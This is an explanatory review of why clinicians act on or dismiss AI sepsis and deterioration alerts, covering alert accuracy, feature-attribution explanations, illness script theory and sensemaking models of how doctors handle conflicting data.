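# How Clinicians' Mental Models Shape Whether an AI Risk Alert Is Acted On or Dismissed

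## What a risk alert tells a clinician, and what it leaves out

A risk alert is a message in a hospital's electronic record warning that a patient's chance of a harmful event, such as sepsis, a sudden decline or death, has passed a set level. An AI model calculates each patient's risk many times a day, and the alert goes to a nurse, a doctor or an emergency team, often without reasons. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes clinicians as the final filter on AI output, often with little insight into how or why the model produced it. Clinicians compare the alert with what they already know about the disease and the patient, and when it seems not to fit, they often continue as before. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how often it causes harm.

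Risk alerts most often target sepsis and clinical deterioration. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. A 2026 review, *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, estimates 21.4 million sepsis deaths worldwide in 2021. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, calls it a clinical diagnosis.

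Clinical deterioration is a wider category that isn't tied to a particular disease. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as death on an ordinary ward, or a direct move from the ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of a score. Of almost 363,000 hospital stays in their data, 4.6% included such a death or transfer.

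### From measurements to a warning

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a good example of how an alert is produced. Epic Systems, the large American vendor of hospital record software that makes the model, counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' assessments and the drugs a patient has received. The developers began with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 features, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. These features feed a gradient-boosted tree model, which is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees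 before it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score rises above a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis.

The model learns what sepsis looks like from past hospital stays, which someone must first label as sepsis or not. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires failing organs and signs that clinicians suspected an infection, meaning they ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what earlier clinicians thought, and Wong and colleagues concede that it misses any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them, depending on the definition.

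A risk score is easy to mistake for a percentage. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 on the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterioration model that uses 97 inputs, including trends over time, to estimate the probability of death or intensive care within 24 hours, then rescales that probability to run from 0 to 100. A score of 93 marks moderate risk on this scale. In the retrospective data, 9% of scores of 93 or more came before an actual deterioration, so a doctor who read 93 as a percentage would overestimate the risk about tenfold.

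A score also doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital. Wong and colleagues found that the Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

### How often the warning is right

Three measures describe an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. This is the measure that matters to a clinician looking at an alert, and unlike the other two, it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

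If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 40 of the 50. It also flags 10% of the other 950 patients, which makes 95 false alerts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. In general form, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

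PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If only 20 of the 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same model gives 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the share of alerts that are true falls to 14%. At the original 5% rate, an alert raises a patient's chance of sepsis from 5% to 30%. This sixfold increase makes the alert informative, even though it is still more likely to be false than true.

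Models in use do worse than the example. At the 60% sensitivity threshold, Wong and colleagues found positive predictive values between 13% and 26% across four US health systems. Tuttle and colleagues, who ran the untuned version of the same model silently at three hospitals near Boston, found 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. Those figures count each hospital stay once, but clinicians see alerts one at a time, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. Counted that way, the value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Deterioration scores do little better. Edelson and colleagues compared six and found values of 6% to 17% at a moderate threshold and 14% to 23% at a high one. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, had a higher share of true alerts than two of the three commercial AI models in that comparison.

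A hospital can cut false alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more patients. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 cut-off from 93 to 97, the share of alerts that were true rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, while sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. Another common remedy is to mute the alert for some hours after it fires. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the model then distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients barely better than chance. They suggest this is probably because an early false alert silences a later true one. Wong and colleagues are more favourable to muting because it reduces interruptions, but they agree that it cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate. Better models may help somewhat. Wong and colleagues note that published results for a few less widely used sepsis systems, including TREWS, are generally stronger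 than Epic's.

### What an unexplained prediction omits

If the screen shows only that a deterioration score is above the threshold, the clinician does not learn which disease might be responsible, what evidence the score is based on, what has changed since yesterday, how uncertain the prediction is, or what to do next.

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, and heard about nearly all of these gaps. The hospitals' tool, Q-ADDS, scores vital signs from 0 to 8 or more. It is much simpler than a machine-learning model, but its output omits the same information. The most concrete complaints were about missing patient history. One registrar said that some patients' observations "are deranged forever", so a fast pulse means little in one person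 and a lot in another. A junior doctor complained of night-time calls about a patient whose systolic blood pressure was always 95 and had now dipped to 89, just under the limit of 90.

Doctors found the score arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, while nurses cared more about how they should respond to each score. One senior nurse doubted that many clinicians think in probabilities. A score alone also doesn't show when the data behind it are bad. The interviewees described a single odd respiratory rate setting off an unnecessary alert.

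An alert that names a diagnosis can draw clinicians' attention to the wrong problem. A nurse educator in the same study had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis after a warning named it, when the patient's problem was unrelated. Several participants wanted to examine the patient before seeing a suggested diagnosis.

The commonest attempt to supply the missing evidence is feature attribution, an explanation that lists which inputs raised or lowered a prediction, and by how much. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed intensive-care staff a prototype that put the three main factors behind a deterioration alert in order of weight. An invented display of this kind, with the effects in points on the risk score, might read:

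1. Respiratory rate 28 per minute: +14
2. Systolic blood pressure 96 mmHg: +9
3. Temperature 37.0 °C: −3

Two methods produce most such lists. SHAP divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. LIME builds a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to this patient's. Both explain a single prediction, which Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, call a local explanation. A global explanation covers the model as a whole. For instance, Churpek and colleagues report that the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours is among the most important variables in eCARTv5, but that does not explain why a particular patient has a high score.

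Feature attribution closes one of the five gaps, and perhaps part of a second if the listed factors include trends. The sample display still doesn't name a disease or recommend anything. Feature attribution also describes the model's calculation, not the patient's physiology, and the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) warns that these methods do not establish causes. The methods can also disagree. In one of the cases that Rahman and colleagues used, two methods explained the same correct alert. One put the vital sign that had triggered the ward's alarm at the top, while the other left it out of its three factors. The 14 clinicians in the study were not much troubled by this, as long as the alert was correct.

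### Acting, dismissing and not noticing

Acting on an alert means examining the patient, ordering a test, or starting or changing a treatment because of it. A doctor who examines the patient in response to an alert and decides against treatment has therefore acted on it. Under the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guideline, clinicians who suspect sepsis quickly judge how likely an infection is, take blood cultures and measure lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. If sepsis is probable, or the patient is in shock, clinicians should give antibiotics within an hour of recognition. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they can take up to three hours to investigate. If infection looks unlikely, the guideline suggests holding back antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

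Dismissing an alert means noticing it and deciding not to act on it. Clinicians who never saw the alert, because it went to a colleague or disappeared during a series of clicks, have not dismissed it. Alert fatigue is different from dismissal and results from earlier alerts, whatever the merits of the current one. A 2018 review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quotes a definition of alert fatigue as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" after repeated exposure. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the end state as a habit in which clinicians override alerts automatically and miss the true ones.

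Clinicians accept few conventional alerts, which follow fixed rules, such as firing when two drugs interact. Liu and colleagues analysed 2,991,823 firings of 139 different alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2019 and 2020, and users accepted 12.3%. A reminder about incomplete medication lists fired more than 625,000 times, and users accepted it about 2% of the time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of pop-up alerts. An information systems staff member interviewed for the study said that an alert with 20% acceptance would be a really good one. Interviewees often described sepsis warnings as unhelpful, and one clinician said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Yet clinicians in the same study were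 willing to tolerate false alarms when the danger was serious.

Figures for AI predictions are scarcer. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey in which clinicians rated 362 alerts from a sepsis early-warning system used on real patients. Thirty percent of nurses reported that an alert had changed the patient's management, compared with 9% of doctors and other prescribers.

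An acceptance rate is a poor measure of dismissal. Liu and colleagues counted a response as "not accepted" whenever the user acknowledged, overrode or cancelled the alert or took no action in it, so a doctor who closed the window and went straight to the patient would be counted as not accepting it. In two of their cases, overrides that look the same in the data had different explanations. One alert warned against certain painkillers in pregnancy but kept firing on the ward for women who had already given birth, so the hospital switched it off there. Another flagged suicidal patients, and staff attached to a psychiatric consultation service tended not to accept it. The clinicians who reviewed that pattern thought the alert was right and the staff needed retraining. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the general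 point that an override does not necessarily mean fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

### A model of the disease and a model of the tool

Clinicians bring two mental models to an alert. The first is of the disease, and covers how sepsis arises, what it looks like early and late, and which patients get it. Medical education researchers call this knowledge an illness script. The second is of the AI tool, and covers which data it uses, how often it has been right, and which kinds of patients it tends to get wrong.

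A clinician's judgment of a patient can conflict with their experience of the tool. A doctor may see no signs of sepsis but hesitate to dismiss an alert because the last three that seemed this unlikely were correct. Another may find an alert quite plausible but discount it because the tool flags almost everyone after major surgery.

Clinicians often have little of the second kind of knowledge. Nurses told Blythe and colleagues that nobody at their hospital seemed to understand how Q-ADDS arrived at its scores, even though they had been trained in it. A poor explanation can also make clinicians' understanding worse. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), the physicians who tested designs for a ventilator tool unanimously rejected one that reduced the model to simple rules. One wrote "False security,"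 and they feared that users would mistake the rules for the system itself.

A list of contributing factors can serve either model. A clinician may use it to ask whether a respiratory rate of 28 and a falling blood pressure make sense as early sepsis, or whether the tool has relied on a faulty reading. The people Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted both explanations that matched their own reasoning and evidence that the system was accurate. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most for establishing trust at the start, and that experience of the tool's usefulness gradually becomes more important. This conclusion rests on interviews with 14 people, most of whom had used only decision tools without AI. If it holds on the wards, a hospital would do more to get a neglected alert used by showing staff its track record than by adding explanations. But if clinicians judge each alert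 mainly by whether it fits what they know of the disease, the alert will also need clinical information they can check against the patient.

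## How doctors store knowledge of disease, and how experience changes it

How a doctor has organised their knowledge of a disease affects whether an alert fits that knowledge, and doctors who learned from the same textbooks can organise it quite differently. Medical education researchers have studied this since the 1970s. In their main account, illness script theory, a doctor keeps the knowledge of a disease as one connected package, and a few early features of a patient can bring the whole package to mind.

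### The three parts of a script

The idea came from psychology, where Schank and Abelson used the word "script" in 1977 for the knowledge that lets people follow routine events. Someone who hears that a friend ate at a restaurant will assume that the friend ordered and paid, even if the friend mentions neither. Custers (2015), in *Thirty years of illness scripts*, traces the word's move into medicine. Clancey wrote in 1983 that bacterial infections tend to run the same course: an organism enters the body, reaches the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. A year later Feltovich and Barrows gave the illness script three parts:

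- Enabling conditions: facts about the patient and the setting that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, occupation, habits and inherited risk.
- Fault: what goes wrong in the body.
- Consequences: the complaints, signs and symptoms that follow from the fault.

*Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge* (Charlin, Tardif and Boshuizen, 2000) describes a script as a set of slots. Each slot can take several values, including a default that the doctor assumes until something contradicts it. In the paper's example, sinusitis, the default for pain is pain just below the eye, but a dull pressure over the cheek also fits. The paper adds that scripts include knowledge of what to do. A script for sepsis in this format might look like the one below, though the details would vary between doctors.

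| Part | Slot | Default value | Other values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Age | Over 65 | Newborn, or any age with another risk |
| | Immune defences | Weakened by diabetes, steroids or cancer treatment | Normal |
| | Route of infection | Recent surgery, a catheter or a drip | Injected drugs, a wound, none found |
| Fault | Process | An infection triggers an uncontrolled response; blood vessels widen and leak, and organs run short of oxygen | |
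| Consequences | Temperature | Fever with shivering | Normal or low, especially in old age |
| | Pulse | Fast | Normal in a patient on beta-blockers |
| | Breathing | Fast | Normal early on |
| | Blood pressure | Falling | Normal early on |
| | Mental state | New confusion | Clear |
| | Lactate | Raised | Normal early on |
| Action | Next step | Cultures, lactate, prompt antibiotics | Rapid investigation if the diagnosis is doubtful |

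The last column matters a great deal for whether a doctor believes an alert. A doctor whose script for sepsis requires a fever will find a sepsis alert hard to believe when the patient's temperature is 37.0 °C, but one who has seen old people die of sepsis without a fever may not find it odd.

### From the first cue to a working diagnosis

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a consultation with a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and says that the headache started slowly. These cues activate the doctor's migraine script, mostly without the doctor being aware of it. The script leads the doctor to expect severe, throbbing pain that light makes worse, and the doctor asks about these features to check how well the patient fits. If the answers match, the doctor may assume that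 sleep relieves the headache without asking.

If the patient also has a fever, a script for brain abscess comes to mind as well, and the doctor has to weigh the two. In Charlin and colleagues' sinusitis example, a bloody nasal discharge is an unacceptable value, so the doctor drops sinusitis and considers cancer of the sinus. Acceptable values support a script more strongly the closer they are to the default. Once enough have accumulated, the doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops looking.

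By then some slots contain findings the doctor observed, some information recalled from memory, and others unchecked defaults. The result is a frame, which is the doctor's current account of this particular patient's condition. The data/frame theory, a more general theory of how people make sense of events, takes its name from the same idea.

Theorists disagree about whether doctors retrieve scripts or build them. Feltovich and Barrows thought that a doctor builds a new script for each patient, that no patient matches perfectly, and that the doctor reasons about why an expectation has failed. Charlin and colleagues think doctors retrieve a stored script and match it by association, with little causal reasoning in familiar cases. The difference matters when a finding is surprising, such as a septic patient having no fever. A doctor who builds an explanation can look for the reason, whereas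 a doctor who matches by association depends on a stored script that already includes "no fever" among the values that fit sepsis.

### How scripts develop

*How expertise develops in medicine* (Schmidt and Rikers, 2007) illustrates the change with a case of sepsis. A young man who may inject drugs arrives with shaking chills, a temperature of 41 °C, a pulse of 124, a blood pressure of 110/40 and puncture wounds in his arm. A sixth-year medical student explains that dirty needles let bacteria into the blood, the immune reaction causes the fever and chills, and bacterial toxins widen the arteries, so the blood pressure drops. An internist says only that the man has developed sepsis from contaminated needles, using the word "sepsis" to cover that whole chain of causes.

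Schmidt and Rikers call this compression "encapsulation", the second of four stages in their theory. Students first build detailed networks of causes and effects. With use, these networks shrink into a few clinical concepts. Contact with patients then adds enabling conditions and turns the concepts into scripts. Finally, doctors store individual patients as examples, and sometimes diagnose a new patient by recalling an earlier one.

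*Knowledge Development and Restructuring in the Domain of Medicine* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and colleagues, 1995) tested two parts of this theory. In one experiment, 72 medical students from three different years and 24 internists read two written cases and explained what was happening in the patient's body. Diagnostic accuracy rose with training. The number of detailed biological concepts in the explanations first rose and then fell, while the number of summarising concepts rose steadily, which is the pattern encapsulation would produce.

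In the other experiment, 88 students, trainees and experienced family physicians described diseases from memory. More experienced participants devoted a smaller share of their statements to the fault and a larger share to enabling conditions, while signs and symptoms made up about two-thirds at every level. Trainees named many enabling conditions when Boshuizen and colleagues asked them for a typical patient with the disease, but far fewer when asked for the clinical picture. Experienced physicians gave much the same answer to both questions. The trainees evidently knew the enabling conditions, but these did not come to mind with the rest of the disease. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998), in *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise*, also found that people named more enabling conditions for a disease if they had seen more patients with it.

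A study by Hobus, which Schmidt and Rikers describe, shows how much this knowledge helps doctors diagnose. Hobus gave general practitioners 16 very short cases, each consisting of one complaint and some enabling conditions. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost twice as many correctly as inexperienced ones, but the difference disappeared when Hobus removed the enabling conditions. The result applies to first impressions of brief written cases, not to full consultations. Still, the sample alert in the previous section listed breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, which are all consequences. An experienced doctor who knows the patient can supply the missing enabling conditions, but a junior doctor may not think to do so.

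Two findings complicate the four-stage theory. First, experts keep their knowledge of physiology. When van de Wiel and colleagues asked people to explain 20 clinical concepts, doctors gave fuller and better explanations than students did, and Patel and colleagues found that experts use more biomedical concepts when a case is hard. Schmidt and Rikers concede that it is unclear how much experts use such knowledge in everyday practice. Second, scripts seem to appear earlier than the theory suggests. *Thirty years of illness scripts* points out that even lay people have rough ones, for instance from campaigns on how to recognise a stroke, and Custers (2018) later found script-like knowledge in a memory experiment even among students with little experience of the diseases. Experience probably does more to improve existing scripts than to create new ones.

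### What experts gain, and what it costs them

Experts can work from very little information. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) cites studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy after seeing them for a fifth of a second. Custers and colleagues found that once people knew the disease, they processed typical findings faster than atypical ones, and another group replicated this. The evidence that experts also cope better than students with time pressure is weaker. In an early experiment, shorter reading times worsened students' explanations but not experts', but Boshuizen and colleagues did not find that difference when they repeated the experiment with new cases.

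Experts process typical findings with little effort, so they can attend to whatever is unusual. In research that Schmidt and Rikers review, advanced students responded only to whether the symptoms were typical of the disease, while experts also responded to whether the patient was the sort of person who gets it. Paediatricians in one study had trouble recalling former patients' symptoms and filled them in from their knowledge of the disease, but they remembered features that had both departed from the script and mattered to the diagnosis.

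The paediatricians' errors show that scripts can lead doctors to mistake an assumption for an observation. Arkes and Harkness found in 1980 that diagnosticians often "recognised" typical symptoms that the case description had never mentioned. In a study reported by Charlin and colleagues, however, physicians made only a few such errors. Charlin and colleagues suspect that written cases hide the problem because they already include all the information, whereas a doctor who feels sure at the bedside may not ask for it. If so, a doctor might dismiss a sepsis alert partly because they assumed a finding was normal when nobody had checked it.

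Doctors can also settle on a diagnosis before they have enough information to rule out the alternatives. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, a 2023 paper, calls this premature closure and describes it as a common cause of diagnostic error. Script theory helps explain it. Signs rarely point to only one disease, and a fast pulse two days after bowel surgery could come from pain, dehydration, bleeding or sepsis. The first script that comes to mind will therefore have some support, and its defaults can fill the remaining slots.

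### Rival accounts of clinical reasoning

Other researchers explain clinical reasoning by its method, by how people choose actions, or by the kinds of thinking involved. Suppose the patient with the fast pulse is 70, the doctor has attributed the pulse to pain, and a sepsis alert appears. These accounts lead to different expectations about what the doctor will do.

The oldest account is hypothesis testing, which Elstein and colleagues set out in 1978. Doctors form a few hypotheses early, work out what else should be true if each is correct, and gather evidence to decide between them. On this account, the alert adds a hypothesis that the doctor should test, perhaps by measuring lactate. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* (2020) explains that Elstein's group thought experts and novices used the same method, and that later studies found it of little use without well-organised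 knowledge of the particular disease. Another objection, quoted in the 2018 history *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, came from McGuire, who doubted that ideas that "pop" into a doctor's head within moments are hypotheses at all and thought they looked more like pattern matching. Charlin and colleagues reconcile the two views by treating script activation as the source of doctors' hypotheses, which they then check deliberately.

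Recognition-primed decision, a model that the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studies of firefighters, mainly describes how people choose an action. An experienced person recognises a situation as familiar, thinks of an action that usually works, imagines carrying it out, and goes ahead unless the imagined result looks bad, all without comparing options. According to figures cited in *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* (2023), firefighters made 80% to 90% of their decisions in difficult situations this way, and anaesthetists managing difficult airways made 91%. If the surgical doctor works this way, more pain relief is the obvious next step, and the alert will change the plan only if it makes the situation look unfamiliar or the plan look dangerous. But the figures come from emergencies that allow little time, whereas a doctor with a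 stable patient on a ward can usually wait for a blood result.

Dual process theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (Type 1), such as pattern recognition, from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2), such as working through the possibilities one by one. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* (Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues, 2021) describes a disagreement among the theory's supporters about when Type 2 thinking starts. Croskerry holds that it begins when recognition fails, whereas Pelaccia holds that doctors always use it to check their first impression. If Croskerry is right, a doctor who has confidently recognised post-operative pain may give the alert no real thought. If Pelaccia is right, the doctor will do some checking, but mostly for pain. The paper also cites a review which found that doctors reason more analytically when they have time, when the stakes are high and when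 the case is ambiguous. The same doctor might therefore investigate an alert on a quiet afternoon and dismiss an identical one during a busy night.

Script theory emphasizes what the doctor knows. If the doctor's script for sepsis includes recent bowel surgery and allows for a normal temperature, the alert will seem plausible. If not, extra time to think may not help much. This conflicts with a popular reading of dual process theory, in which errors come from hasty thinking and doctors should slow down. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that the evidence does not support that reading. Biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally to diagnostic failure, and training doctors to resist bias has had inconsistent results. *Diagnosing virtual patients* (2023) observes that most researchers now combine the two theories, using scripts to help explain where a quick judgment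 comes from and dual process theory to help explain when a doctor will question it.

### Gaps in knowledge at work

Three interview and observation studies followed doctors' thinking about real patients. None involved an AI alert, but they show what doctors do when they don't know enough about a disease.

For *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition*, Assadi, Laussen and colleagues (2022) interviewed six cardiac intensive care specialists and seven paediatric emergency physicians at a large children's hospital in Toronto about acutely ill children born with heart defects. These children often arrive with breathing or stomach symptoms that look like ordinary childhood illness but can be signs of heart failure. Five of the seven emergency physicians had worked in their specialty for 5 to 15 years, while three of the six cardiac specialists had worked in theirs for less than five.

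The specialists could start from a brief description of the patient. One said that hearing of a 14-year-old with a repaired tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects, automatically brought to mind the anatomy, the operation and the likely complications. The specialists quickly turned to ruling out a cardiac cause and planned for what might go wrong next. The emergency physicians had trouble picturing the defects from their names, and Assadi and colleagues conclude that they lacked a mental model of them. They gathered data widely, asked parents what was normal for the child, and reacted to results as they came in. They did immediately recognise one pattern, the sudden blue spells of tetralogy of Fallot.

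The knowledge a doctor lacks about a disease is often a default value, the reading to expect in a patient who has it. Assadi and colleagues cite a Michigan survey about children with a single working ventricle, whose blood oxygen saturation is usually below 85%, compared with above 95% in most people. Asked what saturation to expect in these children, 52% of general emergency physicians and 35% of paediatric ones were unsure, and others gave a wrong figure. Without that number, a doctor can't tell whether a reading of 82% is an emergency or normal for the child, and would have the same difficulty with an alert based on that reading.

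Despite this gap, the emergency physicians kept a broad list of possible diagnoses instead of settling on one early. This is good practice in an emergency department, though Assadi and colleagues think it can delay treatment for these children. A doctor without a script may therefore be more open to an alert than a specialist, but less able to judge it. The study can't establish how large such effects are, because it covered 13 doctors at one hospital who were describing cases from memory.

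In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023) asked seven newly qualified doctors in a Danish emergency department to think aloud while treating a patient aged 60 or over, then went through the transcript with them days or weeks later. The doctors had an average of two and a half months of experience. Several changed their minds readily. One, "Ellen", was fairly sure from the notes that an 83-year-old who had fallen had bleeding around the brain. When the ambulance crew reported no neurological symptoms and only slightly raised blood pressure, she attributed the blood pressure to stress. A severe, slowly building headache then made her consider concussion. After a normal brain scan, she concluded that the medical setting itself had raised the patient's blood pressure.

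"Daniel" had no script to revise. His patient, also 83, had a painful artificial hip, and the X-ray looked unusual. A fellow resident said it was clearly a dislocation. Daniel had never seen one but she had, and he later described his trust in her as "blind faith". A senior doctor asked for the side view and found that the joint's plastic liner had broken. Daniel had not known the liner existed. He could not check the resident's suggestion against his own knowledge, so he relied on her. A junior doctor who receives an unexplained prediction about an unfamiliar disease is in a similar position, except that the doctor can't ask the model which cases it was trained on.

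The Danish cases also suggest that the line between novices and experts is not always sharp. "Christina" suspected a broken ankle before she met her patient, because the woman had osteoporosis and earlier fractures. The examination suggested a sprain, but Christina ordered an X-ray because of the osteoporosis, and it showed a possible fracture. She was three months into her first job and already using an enabling condition, though a well-known one that she could have learned from any textbook.

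In the septic shock study, the problem was a rule the doctors used. Mansoori, Gravitz and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis to Evaluate Resident Physician Decision Making*, interviewed 11 third-year residents in an American intensive care unit, typically a week after each had treated a patient with septic shock. Residents often decided how much intravenous fluid to give by the total already given, and assumed that a patient who had received more than three to five litres would not benefit from more. They used the same rule to disregard evidence-based measures that predict whether a patient will respond to fluid. The study also found signs of premature closure, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and a preference for leaving things as they were.

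Of the three studies, this one most resembles dismissing an alert, because the residents set aside relevant information about the patient in front of them. Mansoori and colleagues interviewed no senior doctors for comparison, so the study can't show whether inexperience was the reason. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of AI support for sepsis care, several expert clinicians said they had their own approach to fluids and that colleagues might do it differently.

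## The view that alerts fail when they do not fit the doctor's expectations

By the time a risk alert appears, the doctor usually has a working explanation of the patient's condition. The first of three views about dismissal is that doctors act on alerts that agree with this explanation and dismiss alerts that conflict with it, even when the alerts are accurate. A conflicting alert is especially easy to dismiss if it gives no reasons, because it offers no evidence for a different explanation. If this view is right, two doctors with different working diagnoses will respond differently to the same alert about the same patient.

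### How a frame shapes the response to surprise

The most detailed theory behind this view is the data/frame theory of sensemaking, which psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in research for the US Army between 2001 and 2004. Sensemaking means working out what is going on, often after a surprise. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* cites a 2007 version by Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso, and describes the theory as the most popular among researchers who study decisions in natural settings.

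Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. One or two prominent facts, which they call anchors, bring a frame to mind. The frame then determines which other facts seem relevant, what they mean and what to look for next. For example, if a doctor's anchors are "two days after surgery" and "in pain", the frame is likely to be an ordinary recovery, in which a fast pulse is predictable. A doctor whose anchors were "elderly" and "has a urinary catheter" might take the same pulse as a possible sign of infection.

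The theory describes six things people do with frames:

- Elaborating: adding details and filling gaps, for instance by asking how bad the pain is.
- Questioning: noticing that something doesn't match and asking whether the frame is wrong.
- Preserving: keeping the frame by playing down the conflicting data or explaining them away.
- Comparing: considering rival frames and looking for evidence that would tell them apart.
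- Seeking: looking for a frame when none seems to fit.
- Re-framing: adopting a different frame, which can give new importance to facts the person had discarded.

The view that alerts fail for lack of fit is mainly a claim that doctors preserve their existing frame. Sieck and colleagues use the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that minimise contrary evidence. On a ward, examples would be "it's only one reading" or "she's always like that". Preserving a frame isn't necessarily a mistake, because doctors who changed their diagnosis after every odd reading would rarely complete a course of treatment.

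Much of the evidence for the theory comes from army officers. In one experiment, six expert and six novice specialists read situation reports from peacekeeping operations in Bosnia, one at a time, and commented on what was happening. Both groups looked for connections between reports in the same ways, but novices were more likely to treat important signals as noise and less likely to question the quality of the data. A later experiment used a scenario in which Serb students in Kosovo stopped riding a bus after the US military reduced its escort. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped, compared with 4% of trained officers who had no field experience.

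These results complicate the case for the view. Experts were the most ready to question a surprising fact, but confidence also tended to rise with experience. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on whether experts fixate less "quite mixed", and they acknowledge that the six activities need more precise definitions. The theory describes what preserving and questioning look like, but it can't currently predict which one a particular doctor will do in response to a particular alert.

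### Seven responses to anomalous data

Research on science education gives a finer classification. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected examples of scientists, students and other adults facing evidence that contradicted their theories, and identified seven responses, only one of which involves giving up the theory. The responses differ in whether people accept the data as valid, whether they can explain the data or why they reject it, and whether they change their theory.

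The last column of this table applies the seven responses to a doctor who thinks a patient is recovering normally and then receives a sepsis alert. The clinical examples are invented.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Has an explanation? | Changes the theory? | What the doctor might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Close the alert without thinking about it |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | Blame a faulty reading or an unreliable tool |
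| Exclude | Makes no judgement | No | No | Decide that the score is a matter for another team |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Assume that tomorrow's routine blood tests will explain it |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Agree that the pulse is fast, but attribute it to pain |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | In part | Decide that the patient is recovering but a little dehydrated, and give fluid |
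| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspect sepsis, take cultures and measure lactate |

In the first five rows, the doctor dismisses the alert. The sixth is harder to classify because the doctor acts because of the alert but still doesn't suspect sepsis. A hospital that counts responses might record this as a success.

Chinn and Brewer later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998). The results largely supported it, but Chinn and Brewer added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid. Many clinicians who receive an unexplained prediction probably respond this way.

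Several experiments in the 1993 review show how readily people reject data when they have an excuse. In a French classroom study, students who believed that a light bulb uses up electric current saw meters on either side of the bulb give the same reading, and many concluded that the equipment was broken. In a chemistry laboratory, 45% of undergraduates blamed error for correct results that contradicted their beliefs, and nearly half of those students could only vaguely explain what had gone wrong.

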